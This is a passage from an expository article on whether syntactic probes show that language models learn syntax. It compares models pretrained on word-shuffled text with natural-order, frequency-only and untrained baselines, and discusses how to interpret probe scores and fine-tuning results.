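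Another objection is that a sentence's probability also depends on its length, how common its words are and how plausible it is. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, therefore looked for grammaticality in the vectors of 25 models, using one of the simplest possible probes. It subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical training sentences from that of the grammatical ones:

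$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

Once the vectors are centred on their overall mean, the probe classifies a new sentence with vector $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^{\top}x$ is positive. The researchers usually fitted the probe to 1,600 sentences, and report that it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models. The separation also held for grammatical phenomena absent from the probe's training data and, to some extent, for other languages.

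The same probe could help explain why the word-shuffled model fails on agreement. If the probe could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the model's vectors, the model would contain relevant information that it does not use in its predictions. If it could not, the low minimal-pair score would be easier to interpret as a sign that the model lacks that information. A researcher would need to test the probe on constructions absent from its training data, since it might otherwise learn the errors typical of one construction.

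### Fine-tuning on GLUE and PAWS

A model pretrained on scrambled text can learn from ordinary sentences during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned their models on PAWS and on tasks from GLUE, a collection of datasets for language understanding. The table shows accuracy on four of the eight tasks.

| Pretraining | QQP: same question? | MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | RTE: a smaller version of the same task | PAWS: same meaning? |
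|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 91.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Runs of four shuffled | 91.4% | 83.8% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 91.0% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 90.2% | 77.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% |
| Frequency-only | 85.6% | 71.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| No-position | 87.8% | 63.4% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Untrained | 81.5% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

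On average across the tasks scored by accuracy, which exclude CoLA, the word-shuffled model scores only 3.3 points below the natural-order model, while the frequency-only model scores about 18 points below it. The parsing probe did not separate the word-shuffled and frequency-only models, but their task accuracy differs greatly, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts.

Shuffling words across whole passages instead of within sentences increases the average loss to about 10 points. Information about which words share a sentence is evidently more useful than information about which words share a passage. Word frequencies add very little by themselves, since a model trained on words drawn with equal probability did about as well as the frequency-only model.

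The no-position model, which had learned little in pretraining, is also about 18 points behind. It had no position embeddings during fine-tuning either, so it still could not learn word order. Its PAWS score was bound to be low because many PAWS pairs differ mainly in word order. The comparison shows that the word-shuffled model benefits from having position embeddings, but it gives little evidence of how much syntax that model learned in pretraining.

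QQP is a poor test of pretraining, since even the untrained model reaches 81.5%. Earlier studies had found that many such tasks hardly depend on word order. Pham and colleagues shuffled test sentences for all of GLUE, while Gupta and colleagues and Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues reported similar results for several tasks in 2021. The models in those studies were pretrained on ordinary text, so it remained unclear where they had learned whatever word-order information they used.

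### Learning word order during fine-tuning

The word-shuffled model may score high because the tasks don't require word order, or because it learns the order it needs during fine-tuning. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on examples with shuffled words, then tested them on ordinary sentences.

| Task | Natural-order model, ordinary examples | Natural-order model, shuffled examples | Word-shuffled model, ordinary examples | Word-shuffled model, shuffled examples |
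|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| MRPC | 89.1% | 79.7% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| RTE | 73.6% | 57.9% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 73.3% |

Both explanations are partly right. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the word-shuffled model loses only about one point when the fine-tuning examples are shuffled too, so it can evidently do most of the task from the words alone. On PAWS, the same shuffling lowers its score by 16 points. The model saw no ordinary sentences in pretraining, so it must have learned to use the word order that accounts for those 16 points during fine-tuning.

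The word-shuffled model still scores 73.3% on PAWS after fine-tuning on shuffled text, well above the untrained model's 56.6%. Some pairs probably differ in vocabulary, because the dataset's creators produced part of it by translating sentences into another language and back. Sinha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the distance between swapped words reveals some of the answers.

The natural-order model is less suitable for this experiment. After fine-tuning on shuffled sentences, it does worse than the word-shuffled model on RTE and MRPC. Sinha and colleagues suspect that it represents shuffled and ordinary sentences very differently, so what it learns from shuffled sentences does not transfer to ordinary ones. It loses 16 points on RTE, compared with less than 3 for the word-shuffled model, and part of that loss may therefore come from unfamiliar input.

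Learning word order at this stage requires more examples. Sinha and colleagues measured this with minimum description length, which treats learning as data compression. If a model can predict the correct answers confidently after a few examples, recording those answers takes few extra bits. If it needs thousands of examples first, the early answers take many more bits. They trained on blocks of increasing size, from 64 examples to 10,000, and measured the number of bits needed.

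The natural-order model consistently had the shortest description length. Its advantage was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, the tasks that depend most on word order. On PAWS, the advantage was greatest at the start of fine-tuning and shrank as the other models learned the word-order information they lacked. A comparison of only the scores after full fine-tuning does not show this advantage.

### Harder tasks and larger gaps

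Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that GLUE was too easy to show the value of word order, so they fine-tuned the released models on SuperGLUE, a harder collection, and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The scores in the table are averages of three runs, and all are accuracies except ReCoRD's, which is F1.

| Task | Natural order | Runs of four | Single words | Frequency-only | No-position |
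|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: which cause or effect is more likely? | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 77.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| WiC: same sense of a word? | 67.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 55.4 |
| ReCoRD: reading comprehension | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Winograd schemas | 73.5 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 52.7 |

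On COPA and MultiRC, another reading task, the word-shuffled model trailed the natural-order model by an average of only 1.75 points. On the other six tasks, the average gap was 8.1 points, more than twice the gap on GLUE.

The Winograd schemas show most clearly why word order matters. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom to work out that *he* is Sid. Either man could have done the explaining, so the words without their order do not settle the question. On these puzzles the word-shuffled model did no better than the frequency-only model, although it had done better on GLUE.

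WinoGrande and ReCoRD also had large gaps, and their creators had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that such filtering forces models to rely at least partly on word order. This fits the GLUE results, where the easiest tasks for an untrained model were also among those least affected by shuffling.

The gap in points can still be misleading. ReCoRD has the largest gap in the table, at 12.4 points, but the word-shuffled model keeps about 70% of the natural-order model's lead over the frequency-only model. On WinoGrande the gap is only 7.2 points, but the word-shuffled model keeps only about a third of the lead. COPA's small gap means less because the natural-order model itself is only 5.5 points ahead of the frequency-only model. On MultiRC, the gap grows from 1.6 points to 6.9 when a question counts as correct only if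 all its answers are right.

### What knowledge of synonyms leaves unexplained

One version of the co-occurrence explanation is that pretraining helps mainly by revealing which words are synonyms, because synonyms appear in similar contexts. Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested this version in *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits of Masked Language Model Pretraining*.

Researchers invented a language in which every meaning has two words, and used two sets of probabilities to decide which meanings follow one another. In one corpus, they chose between the two words at random, so synonyms had the same contexts. In the other, they used each word of a pair with only one of the two sets, so synonyms had different contexts. They pretrained a masked language model on each corpus and fine-tuned both models to detect whether certain meanings appeared in a certain order.

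The model that could learn the synonyms needed fewer fine-tuning examples than the second model when the examples used both vocabularies. After fine-tuning on one vocabulary, it could partly handle the other, which the second model could not do at all. This ability faded with more fine-tuning unless a tenth of the examples used the other vocabulary. But when the test sentences kept the vocabulary and changed which meanings followed one another, the two models did equally well. Both beat a model without pretraining, so pretraining had helped in some way unrelated to synonyms.

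Chiang and Yogatama then looked for the effect of synonyms in BERT, using MNLI and a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced a word or phrase $a$ in a test example $x$ with a paraphrase $b$, such as *tasty* with *delicious*, and measured two changes:

$$D_f = \mathrm{TV}\big[f(x),\, f(x_{a\to b})\big], \qquad D_{f_0} = \mathrm{TV}\big[f_0(\text{context}\mid a),\, f_0(\text{context}\mid b)\big]$$

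$f$ is the fine-tuned model and $f_0$ is the original BERT. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The first quantity measures how much the paraphrase changes the fine-tuned model's answer. The second measures how much BERT's predictions for a missing word differ when the word is next to $a$ rather than $b$, for example before "is tasty" rather than "is delicious".

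If fine-tuned models handled paraphrases well because BERT had learned which expressions were equivalent, the two quantities should be strongly correlated, but their correlation stayed below 0.15 on both tasks. The correlation may be weak partly because a single missing word is a crude measure of what BERT knows about a phrase.

The study is evidence against synonymy fully explaining why pretraining helps, but co-occurrence includes much more than synonymy. A model pretrained on shuffled sentences can learn that *chef*, *onion* and *chopped* belong together, though they aren't synonyms. Chiang and Yogatama did not test relations of this kind, so their results don't show how much of the word-shuffled model's success on GLUE depends on such relations.

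## Deciding what a probe score shows

A shuffled model's score is easier to judge when the natural-order and frequency-only models set the scale. The retained share is the part of the natural-order model's lead over the frequency-only model that a shuffled model keeps:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{shuffled} - \text{frequency-only}}{\text{natural-order} - \text{frequency-only}}$$

A share of 1 means that shuffling did not lower the score, and a share of 0 means that the shuffled model did no better than a model that had learned only how common each word is.

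### Calculating the retained share

On TopConstituents, the natural-order model scored 78.26%, the word-shuffled model 70.94% and the frequency-only model 61.54%. The natural-order model therefore scored 16.72 points above the frequency-only model. The word-shuffled model scored 9.40 points above it, which is 0.56 of the natural-order model's lead. The table repeats this calculation for other probing results from Sinha and colleagues. The parsing and part-of-speech results are for the MLP probe on the Penn Treebank.

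| Task | Shuffled model | Natural-order lead (points) | Retained share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Single words | 6.92 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Parsing | Runs of four | 6.92 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BigramShift | Single words | 24.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CoordInversion | Single words | 14.61 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Parts of speech | Single words | 2.95 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TopConstituents | Single words | 16.72 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
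| SubjNumber | Single words | 13.80 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| TreeDepth | Single words | 3.44 | 2.24 | 0.54 |

The standard errors reflect how much the scores varied between the three runs of each model. For a retained share $R$, the usual approximation is

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{s_S^2 + (1-R)^2 s_F^2 + R^2 s_N^2}}{N-F}$$

Here $N$ and $F$ are the mean scores of the natural-order and frequency-only models. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of one model's runs divided by √3, and $S$ stands for the shuffled model.

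Two standard errors either side of 0.80 give a range of about 0.5 to 1.1, so the model trained on runs of four may have kept anywhere from half to all of the lead on parsing. Its share is indistinguishable from the 0.67 of the model trained on runs of two. These ranges are probably too narrow, since three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The 2.24 for TreeDepth is meaningless as a share, because the word-shuffled model outscored the natural-order model, so the natural-order score cannot serve as the upper reference point. This probably happened because the scores came from the final layer. Using each model's best layer instead might give a usable figure.

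The formula also fails when the two reference models score almost the same. With the linear parsing probe on the Web Treebank, the natural-order model leads by 0.57 points, with a standard error of 4.3, and the word-shuffled model's share is −16.6. It is safer to publish the raw scores beside every share, and to omit the share unless the lead is several times its standard error.

### Why chance is too low a floor

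Sinha and colleagues used a similar measure for their fine-tuning results. Their relative difference is the loss from scrambling as a fraction of the natural-order model's lead over chance:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{natural}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{A_{\text{natural}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

They set chance at 33% for MNLI, 0 for CoLA and 50% for the other tasks. Subtracting $\Delta$ from 1 gives the share of the score retained, where 0 means performance at chance.

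Most of the published values are too small. They match a calculation that subtracts 0.5, rather than 50, from scores on a 100-point scale. The table compares the word-shuffled model's published losses with recalculated ones.

| Task | Loss as published | Loss with chance as floor | Loss with frequency-only model as floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4% |
| QNLI | 3.7% | 8.0% | 13% |
| PAWS | 5.1% | 10.8% | 13% |
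| RTE | 7.0% | 21.8% | 26% |

The choice of floor matters far more for parsing probes. In a 23-word sentence, random guessing finds the right head about 4% of the time. With 4% as the floor, the word-shuffled model keeps 91% of the natural-order model's lead over the floor on the Penn Treebank, but it keeps none of that lead when the frequency-only model is the floor. Using chance as the floor credits the language model with everything the probe learned from almost 40,000 parsed sentences.

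Minimal-pair tests avoid this problem because they involve no training. On Marvin and Linzen's sentences, the frequency-only model scored 50.1%, almost exactly chance, so the word-shuffled model's retained share is 0.54 whether the floor is chance or the frequency-only score.

### The sceptical argument

The case against syntactic probes can be set out in three steps:

1. A word-shuffled model has learned no syntax.
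2. A syntactic probe scores high on it.
3. Therefore, a high probe score is not evidence that a model has learned syntax.

Sinha and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that their probe results may point to deficiencies in how researchers test for syntax, but their conclusion is too broad. A score is evidence of syntax if models that have learned syntax reach it more often than models that have not. A UAS of 79% on the Penn Treebank does not meet this standard. A UAS of 87% is nearly eight standard deviations above the word-shuffled models' average, so it shows that a model of this kind learned something from word order. What it learned may still be much less than a grammar, because a model trained on shuffled runs of four words reached 85.6%.

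The claim that the word-shuffled model has learned no syntax can also be challenged. Ravishankar and colleagues object that information about word order leaked into its training text. The best-documented leak comes from words whose subwords stayed together. It encourages the model to attend to neighbouring tokens but doesn't teach it any rule of English. Sinha and colleagues built the frequency-only corpus from whole words, so it has the same leak. The model trained on that corpus ties with the word-shuffled model on parsing, but the leak may have raised both scores, so the tie doesn't show that the leak is harmless. Reused random seeds could in principle have taught the word-shuffled model real grammar, but its poor results on agreement suggest that it learned little this way.

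Another reply is that the model lacks syntax and the high score comes from the probe. Millière says researchers must rule out this explanation, among others, before crediting a model with linguistic knowledge. The frequency-only model's 80% on parsing strongly supports it. But it fails for SubjNumber, where the word-shuffled model scored 12 points higher than the frequency-only model. Both models were probed with the same kind of classifier, trained on the same sentences, so the difference must come from pretraining.

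That advantage fits a third reply, that syntax can be partly inferred from the words. If so, a word-shuffled model should learn some grammar-related facts and miss others, and its shares of 0.89 on SubjNumber and 0.04 on BigramShift are consistent with this. On this view, "no syntax" is too strong a description of the model.

The replies can all be true at once, but removing the leaks, training the probe on fewer sentences, and testing it on Jabberwocky sentences would help distinguish them.

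### Structure and the means that express it

Whether a model without word order can have learned syntax depends partly on what syntax is. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) separate syntactic structure from what they call coding properties. Syntactic structure is the abstract hierarchy that governs how word meanings combine. Coding properties are the visible features that partly express it, such as word order, function words and word endings.

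The Finnish sentence "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta" ("the dog chased the cat from the room") illustrates the distinction between structure and coding properties. Most linguists would give the Finnish and English sentences a similar structure, with a verb, a subject, an object and a phrase of place. English marks the subject and object by position and the room with *from*. Finnish marks all three with case endings, so the words can change places without changing their roles. Coding properties do not always settle the structure, since *from the room* could also describe the cat.

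Scrambling removes word order, which is only one of the ways a sentence marks grammatical relations. Kulmizev and Nivre give the example "chases the cats the dog", in which an English speaker can still identify the dog as the subject because *chases* needs a singular subject. They conclude that experiments with scrambled word order cannot by themselves show that a model is insensitive to syntax.

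This is a sound objection to the premise that the word-shuffled model has learned no syntax, but it has limited force in English, where agreement doesn't identify the subject if the verb is *chased* or both nouns are singular. The objection also doesn't cover plausibility, which is not a coding property. A model might make *chef* the subject of *chopped* because chefs often chop things. Jabberwocky sentences remove most of that plausibility, so if a word-shuffled model beat the frequency-only model on them, that would be better evidence that it knows some syntax.

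Kulmizev and Nivre are equally cautious about positive results. A model that handles agreement well has shown sensitivity to one coding property, which in English is usually just a choice between two verb forms. The agreement tests therefore show a serious weakness in the shuffled models, but they do not measure a model's whole grammar.

People also cope with some scrambling. Ravishankar and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Mollica and colleagues in which scrambled sentences produced a near-normal response in the brain's language network, as long as words that combine stayed close together. When those words were far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words. Ravishankar and colleagues compare the milder condition to text with shuffled runs of four words, and the harsher one to text with single words shuffled. The retained share for parsing also falls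 between these two kinds of text, from 0.80 to −0.09. The parallel is suggestive, but a brain response and a probe score measure very different things.

### What freer word order would change

Sinha and colleagues tie syntax much more closely to word order, since they hold that syntax concerns the actual order of the words, not the most likely order. For English, this leads to much the same conclusion as the distinction between structure and coding properties. In "the onion chopped the chef", only word order marks the onion as the subject, so on either view a model that never learned to use order should get the sentence wrong.

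The two views lead to different conclusions about languages with freer word order. In Finnish and Turkish, as Ravishankar and colleagues note, word order mainly conveys topic and emphasis, while case endings often mark the roles. If word order is only one of several coding properties, a model pretrained on scrambled Finnish could learn real syntax, and a high probe score would not count against the probe. The reply about actual order is much weaker for these languages, because several orders can share one dependency tree, so a model could recover the tree without recovering the order.

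Sinha and colleagues leave open whether their results are specific to English. The distinction between structure and coding properties implies that a word-shuffled model should keep a larger share of the probe score in Finnish than in English when the probe labels subjects and objects. The difference should be smaller when the probe recovers whole trees, because in a sentence with two verbs and two objects, Finnish case endings mark both nouns as objects but do not show which verb each belongs to.

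Researchers could test whether case is responsible by training a second set of Finnish models on text without case endings. If the retained share then fell, the endings had been providing some of the information that word order can also provide. The study would need to handle subwords especially carefully, because they leak more information about order in Finnish than in English.

### How much the published successes prove

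Studies that probe for syntax usually find it. Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues classified, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The reviewers mention publication bias as a possible reason for this. A study that finds nothing is harder to publish and may never be written up.

The lack of a common standard is at least as serious a problem. The classification relies on researchers' own verdicts, and a researcher who obtained a UAS of 80% would probably report success, even though the frequency-only model reaches the same score. Without a similar comparison model in each study, the 85% does not show how often a model had learned grammar.

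In their review, Graichen and colleagues also found that the success rate of probing studies hardly varies between grammatical phenomena, even though models do much better on some phenomena than on others when researchers test their predictions. If probes measured the knowledge behind those predictions, one would expect them to fail more often where the predictions are poor. Graichen and colleagues conclude that probe success alone does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

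They still believe that language models encode a non-trivial amount of syntax, because tests of the models' predictions and studies of their internal mechanisms both support this. That is reasonable for models trained on ordinary text. It is less certain to hold across languages, since 69% of the 337 articles in the review cover only English and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. English depends heavily on word order, so results from it are a poor guide to how models learn syntax from other cues.

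Researchers may already have become more cautious. Probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing.

How much a single experiment can prove also depends on the question. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to. One positive result is enough to show that a model can learn something, but no number of failures proves that learning it is impossible. The shuffling experiments therefore show that a model can reach a UAS of 79% without natural word order in pretraining, but not that this is the most grammar any model could learn from scrambled text. High GLUE scores also do not show whether language understanding needs syntax, because testing that would require a model that has demonstrably learned syntax and uses it for the task.

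### Testing whether the model uses the structure

A probe shows at most that information about a grammatical feature is present in a model's vectors. Drawing on philosophical work on representation, Millière argues that the model represents the feature only if it also uses that information and can get the feature wrong. Researchers test both requirements by changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

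Millière describes experiments that test whether models use the information probes detect. In one, researchers erased information about grammatical number from BERT's vectors, and BERT then chose verb forms less accurately, so it had been using that information. In another, researchers took sentences on which an older recurrent model had chosen the wrong verb form and shifted its internal activity slightly towards what a probe associated with the correct number. The model's accuracy improved, so it had apparently misrepresented the subject's number. In other experiments, removing information a probe could read sometimes had little effect on predictions.

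The same test would be useful for the word-shuffled model's high score on SubjNumber. If erasing number from the model's vectors left its verb choices unchanged, the classifier would be detecting information that the model does not use for agreement. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervened in a model this way.

Even on individual sentences, an accurate parse tree from the probe does not predict that the model will choose the grammatical sentence. Agarwal and colleagues found that in more than 85% of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, UUAS values for the pairs a model got right largely overlapped with those for the pairs it got wrong.

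They also point out that generally better vectors could raise both probe scores and grammatical accuracy. They used a non-syntactic control probe to try to detect this. Adding the control probe's score to the head-predicting probe's score significantly improved the prediction of BLiMP accuracy ($p=0.023$), although the two scores together explained only about 9% of the variation. Comparisons with shuffled models need a similar control, because shuffling may lower parsing scores by making the vectors worse in general.

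### Results and the conclusions they permit

The table works best on one construction at a time. Kulmizev and Nivre cite parsers that had respectable average scores but failed almost completely on certain long-distance constructions. They also warn that a tree score depends on the annotation scheme, for example on whether *from* or *room* is the head of *from the room*. A pattern that holds under both schemes is more likely to reflect the model than the annotators' choices.

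| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A natural-order model scores high, with no comparison model | A trained probe can predict the structure from these vectors. The knowledge may come from the model or from the probe's training. |
| All models score about the same, as with a full parser | The probe can learn the task without help from pretraining, so the score says almost nothing about the language model. |
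| The word-shuffled and frequency-only models tie, well below the natural-order model, as on parsing and BigramShift | Pretraining on ordered text helps, and co-occurrence adds nothing that this probe can detect. |
| A model trained on shuffled runs matches the natural-order model, while the word-shuffled model does not | Short-range order is enough for this score, which is therefore weak evidence of longer-range structure. |
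| The word-shuffled model nearly matches the natural-order model, and both beat the frequency-only model, as on SubjNumber | Scrambled text supplies most of what the probe needs. If the corpus has no leaks, the source is co-occurrence. |
| The word-shuffled model falls clearly between the other two, as on TopConstituents | Scrambled text supplies part of what the probe needs and natural order supplies more. The retained share estimates the split. |
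| The word-shuffled model beats the natural-order model, as on TreeDepth | The retained share is invalid. Other layers need testing before any conclusion about syntax. |
| A shuffled model scores at chance in every layer | Nothing, until the same code succeeds on the natural-order model. |
| Probe scores are high, but minimal-pair accuracy is low | The model may not use the information, or the probe may have supplied it. |
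| A probe still identifies subject and object after the two nouns change places | The vectors contain information about roles that comes from word order. |
| Erasing a grammatical feature from the vectors damages the predictions that depend on it, while erasing unrelated information does not | The model uses that feature, at least for the constructions in the test. |
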